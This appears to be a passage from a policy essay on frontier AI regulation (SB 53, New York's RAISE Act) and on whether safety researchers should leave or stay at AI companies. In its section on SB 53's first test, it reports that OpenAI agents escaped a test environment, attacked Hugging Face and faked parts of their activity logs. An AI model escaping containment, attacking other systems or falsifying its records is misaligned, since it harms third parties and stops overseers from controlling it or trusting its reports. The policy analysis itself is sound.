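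SB 53 would make the most difference in a case like that one. Breaking an internal procedure was not in itself illegal in 2023, so ordinary whistleblower law might not have protected an employee who reported it. If a large developer now breaks its published framework, any of its employees can tell the attorney general. The law would help someone in Kokotajlo's position much less. It doesn't address companies that take back shares from departing employees, as the Public Press notes, and it doesn't protect public criticism.

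Insiders' experience had shaped California law before. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Ifeoma Ozoma, a former technology worker, co-sponsored the Silenced No More Act, which lets employees discuss harassment and discrimination even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Both that law and SB 53 grew out of a few people's disputes with their employers and gave rights to people who had not been involved in those disputes.

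### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It resembled SB 53 but gave companies only 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. OpenAI and a political group funded partly by its president, Greg Brockman, lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to align the bill with California's. She proposed replacing almost all of its text with SB 53's.

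The sponsors resisted, and the version New York's governor signed in December kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. For whistleblowers, New York relies on an existing law that protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", without requiring 50 casualties. Illinois passed a frontier AI law in 2026. SB 53 therefore gave other states a model, but companies could also offer it as an alternative when a state wanted something stricter.

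### The first test of SB 53

In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only one company, OpenAI, that was clearly subject to all of SB 53's duties. That summer OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 of them joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs. At a hearing on 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

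Most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the exception may not apply. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and officials could reasonably have disagreed about whether it did.

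The state's decision is hard to reconcile with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks so that legislators can write better rules later. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's expert group, contributed to the report. If an attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company is not reportable, the state will miss much of the evidence it most needs.

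The public learned about the attack from OpenAI and from outside investigators it chose to admit. OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier, and they agreed not to examine how well it had responded. Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI might have found it harder to restrict auditors required by law. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53.

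Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders also can't tell whether anyone has used the whistleblower provisions, because reports made under them are confidential. The state's first anonymised summaries of those reports are due on 1 January 2027.

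### Do these laws only write company practice into statute?

Supporters of SB 53 said it required little that was new. Anthropic wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The sponsors said the anonymous channel would codify "an emerging industry norm", since OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes for reporting concerns. Each company also writes its own safety framework, because the law sets no safety standard, and can weaken it later as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

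Anthropic replied that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is plausible, so SB 53 matters most when a company wants to abandon one of these practices. The company can no longer do so secretly without breaking the law, and its employees can report it if it tries.

The fine is probably too small to change such a decision by itself. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $9.6 million a week. If a safety test delayed a launch by a week and cost the company a tenth of that week's revenue, skipping it would save about as much as the maximum fine for one violation. Larger companies would save far more. Bad publicity may worry companies more than the fine. Because the law enforces companies' own promises, it also gives them a reason to promise less.

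The description is mostly accurate for the safety frameworks and model reports, but less so for the whistleblower protections, because a company's internal channel can't give an employee the right to sue over retaliation. Industry groups objected to these protections, and Wiener narrowed them in the final weeks, which suggests that companies expected them to have some effect.

The sponsors of the state laws did not think they had solved the problem. On 3 September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The five signatories, including Wiener, expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The framework would be voluntary, although they had written their laws to reduce reliance on voluntary promises.

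### Washington and the next California bills

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order on 11 December, President Trump told the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold money for high-speed internet. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in November 2026 California was still implementing SB 53.

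Opponents of state laws argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said after the Hugging Face attack that he did not regret doing so and still preferred federal regulation. But Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so blocking the states' rules would have left companies with fewer duties and no national standard.

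Congress could also improve on SB 53's whistleblower protections. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would cover contractors as well as employees and apply nationwide. Like the Senate's liability bills, it will lapse in January 2027 if it hasn't passed.

California legislators took up frontier AI again on 7 December 2026, and *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two of the new bills. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would build on SB 53, and PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want independent auditors stationed at the companies. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit the share of compute companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using new models in that research. The waiting period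 resembles the 14-day rule Anthropic announced a week earlier. The spending minimum would give safety teams a legal claim to resources, which OpenAI's superalignment team never had.

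## Should safety-minded staff leave or stay?

SB 53's whistleblower rules work only if somebody inside a company recognises a danger and is willing to report it. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked the employees most likely to do that to resign. Those who leave and those who stay largely agree about how dangerous AI is but disagree about where a worried person can do most to reduce the danger.

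### Why some people leave

*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addressed researchers Bengio had trained and others who had learned from his work. He argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to ship. He rejected the usual reasons for racing, which are that China must not get there first and, for each American company, that only it would use the technology morally. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time. Independent projects need people, too. Bengio founded one, LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

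Bengio's first claim fits the evidence, since METR found that Anthropic was speeding up despite the safety researchers it employed. But safety work can be useful without slowing anything. A researcher who finds out why a model deceives its testers makes the model less dangerous even if the company releases it the same day. To conclude that such people should leave, Bengio also has to assume that their work does more harm than good, or would do more good elsewhere. Some safety work probably speeds up the race, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product. Testing whether a model can evade its monitors is different, because bad results mostly give the company a reason to wait.

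It is hard to judge whether people would do more good at LawZero. Its new funding could pay 100 researchers $500,000 a year for four years, but that would leave nothing for compute. Bengio concedes that staff at the companies have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. He is also recruiting for his own organisation, and nobody yet knows whether its approach will work.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR because he wanted outsiders to see what the companies were doing. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He says the companies could fix this by restraining themselves together, but they lack the legal protection to do so, and politicians lack the will to step in. He doesn't expect political will to appear while a company could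 lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He thinks even holding progress at its present pace could be a win.

One person can make a large difference at an organisation like METR. Its team at Anthropic that autumn amounted to about two and a half full-time staff, so one more evaluator would have made it 40% larger. However, evaluators see only what the company shows them, as investigators of the Hugging Face attack found at OpenAI. A former insider like Benton knows better than an outsider what to ask for, but he can't make a company hand it over unless the law requires it.

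Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, resigned in late summer 2026 after almost two years there. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how good intentions can feed a race. If employees believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify safety compromises that help it stay there. They also have a reason to think badly of their competitors, because racing against OpenAI is harder to defend the more trustworthy OpenAI seems.

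Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do research that makes models more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Commercial ambition could also explain these changes, and the two motives are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same decisions.

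Zarkesh worried in the letter that Anthropic would find it hard to trust a competitor enough to cooperate. OpenAI had just published its loss curve, and eight days after the letter first appeared, Anthropic published its own, so it was more willing to share information than he had feared. He also doubted that it would accept a binding limit on loss, and that question remains open. Anthropic's objections to such a limit were good, but Zarkesh had warned that there would be reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism.

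Zarkesh asks his former colleagues to question their beliefs, but he doesn't tell everyone to resign. He credits Anthropic for its recent sacrifices, including moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Still, he says he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. Bengio admits he did the same during his decades of research, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. If they are right, people who feel sure they should stay ought to trust that feeling less.

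### Why others stay

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic shares most of these fears. An estimate in his reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation made headlines. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports that he thought the company was doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI could cause human extinction within the next few years, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport.

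The simplest reason for safety-minded staff to stay is access. Much of the world's safety research happens inside the companies, which have the strongest models and the most compute. Outside researchers usually can't study a model that its developer hasn't released. A few important jobs also exist only inside. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the document describing how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Someone will write the document on Claude's behavior whether or not he does, and nobody outside Anthropic can train Claude on a better one.

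Access is only useful if the company listens. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic. It argued that current models are mostly well aligned but that later ones may be much harder to align. He thanked Jan Leike and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, among others, for comments, so his warnings reach people with power. It is harder to show that the warnings changed a decision. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and assigned more researchers to safety. Both actions are consistent with safety staff having influence, but the company's leaders had other reasons for them.

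OpenAI's superalignment team had the same kind of access but could not get the compute it had been publicly promised. A person deciding whether to stay could learn a lot from what their company's safety team has recently requested, what it received, and whether it has ever delayed a launch.

Another argument for staying is that less careful people will take the empty posts. Benton describes colleagues who feel trapped between this worry and the fear that by staying they may take part in enormous harm. The strength of this argument depends on the job. An engineer who makes training faster does much the same work whether or not she worries about it, so replacing her changes little unless she would have refused an assignment or reported a problem. Care matters much more in someone who decides whether a model is safe to release. A company may also not fill a safety post at all. When the superalignment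 researchers resigned, OpenAI disbanded the rest of their team.

Safety staff may also do harm by making a company look more responsible than it is. Their presence reassures customers, officials and new recruits, and they can't control how the company uses their reputations. Frank public statements reduce this problem. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Hubinger's statement was neither a leak nor "a disgruntled exit". Its readers could not reasonably take his job at Anthropic as a sign that he considered the company's plans adequate.

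### What people can say, and what it costs them

Hubinger's example also weakens the claim that people must resign to speak freely, at least for senior staff at Anthropic. Paul Christiano is a similar case at OpenAI. He once led its alignment work and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, as the OpenAI Foundation announced. Some researchers feared he would have to soften his views, but in November, speaking as a private citizen, he argued that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

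That was a firm position, but Christiano is a director, so OpenAI's managers can't fire him. An engineer who said the same might be more likely to lose their job. His formal power also has a gap, because the committee can halt a model's release, but the acceleration he fears could begin while a company is still using the model internally.

Resigning can attract more attention, but how much is unpredictable. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a similar post by Leike in 2024 got 6.1 million, according to Fortune (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million views in two days. Sharma and Coxon left the same company seven months apart, so the hundredfold difference probably had more to do with timing than with resigning itself. Coxon also had help from Hubinger and Marks,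 who could confirm what he said because they still worked there. Someone who resigns mainly to be heard is more likely to reach an audience the size of Sharma's than Coxon's.

Money makes both sides' testimony harder to judge. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, when none of his shares would vest until he had been there for six. Giving them up is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Those who stay have a financial interest in Anthropic. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see Anthropic's shares lose value, but he acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". Hubinger called Anthropic "very good" in a comment on his Effective Altruism Forum page, then told readers to bear in mind that he works there.

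As a precaution, staff who stay can decide in advance what would make them leave, and tell someone outside the company. Suitable conditions are specific, such as the company releasing a model over its safety team's objection or refusing outside evaluators access it had promised them. Someone who waits to decide may be swayed toward staying by their colleagues and by the shares they have gained since.

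### Does one person's choice matter?

A more sceptical view is that competition and law will determine what happens, so it makes little difference where any one person works. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic has made a similar argument about companies, saying that a pause by one would be easy to carry out but would only change who is in the lead. If that is right, one engineer who stops work can't slow the race either.

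This is mostly right about labour, but governments need people who understand AI development to help write the rules. An official might have written a limit on pretraining loss into law without people like Kaplan to point out the flaws in the idea. Former insiders also gave California's legislators much of the case for protecting whistleblowers, and government institutes have relied on people like Christiano, who had trained models before he assessed them.

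One argument for leaving is that evaluators, government institutes and legislators' staffs are small. A few dozen experienced people could transform them, while a company with thousands of employees would be little affected by the loss. But what those people know goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI in 2024 has never seen how it trained its 2026 models. A steady supply of informed outsiders therefore requires some people to stay long enough to learn something useful, and companies to let them talk about it after they leave.

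The effect of leaving also depends on what staff do next. An engineer who moves from one frontier company to another does not help regulators, and one who founds a competitor may speed up the AI race, as Anthropic's founders arguably did.

### Bargaining power as AI does more of the work

Employees have more influence, whether they threaten to leave or argue from within, if the company needs them, and AI is changing whom it needs. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included.

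The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thought that was somewhat high too.

An engineer who no longer writes code may still be essential, because someone has to tell Claude what to do and check the result. But AI makes it easier to cover for her if she leaves, because it can read her code and finish her task. The gap she leaves is shorter, and her successor is closer to her equal. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. A group of engineers who refused to do that work would once have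 had a little leverage, but now would have almost none.

Automation has also reached research, including safety research. Anthropic gave AI agents the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which OpenAI's superalignment team had worked on in 2023. The agents' score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model 80%, reaching 65% would close a quarter of the gap.

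Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Two researchers each paid $500,000 a year would cost about $19,000 for that week, so the agents closed roughly four times as much of the gap for similar money. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

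Anthropic considers research taste, which it describes as choosing problems and knowing which results to trust, the main advantage people still have. Suppose a project needs 40 engineers to write code and run experiments, and five senior researchers to decide which experiments are worth running. AI then makes the engineers four times as productive but doesn't help the senior researchers. The same project now needs only ten engineers, and if one of them resigns, the company has 30 others to choose from. To keep all 40 busy, it would have to run four projects, which would take 20 senior researchers, 15 more than it has. Either way engineers become easier to replace, and in the second case good senior researchers also become scarcer.

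Companies still offer a few top researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that they consider these researchers' judgement scarce. Layoffs, meanwhile, have made protest riskier for ordinary engineers. High pay is imperfect evidence of scarce judgement, since companies also pay to keep secrets from competitors, but that also gives these researchers leverage.

Safety-minded staff may lose leverage as AI models get better at making research decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had its models propose a next step. A model from November 2025 made the better choice 51% of the time, and one from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor and another copy of Claude judged the choices.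 The improvement over five months is the more worrying result for staff who are saving their leverage for later.

For now, bargaining power is moving to senior researchers, who have seldom used it against their employers. They tend to own more shares and to be closer to the executives, and Turner could not get even Jeff Dean to take up his proposal at Google. Mass protest is also losing force because the employees who sign petitions are becoming easier to replace. Automation may also reduce how much the public learns about these projects. Google's work on Maven became public because enough employees knew about it and objected. If a few researchers and many AI agents could do a similar project, far fewer people could tell anyone about it.
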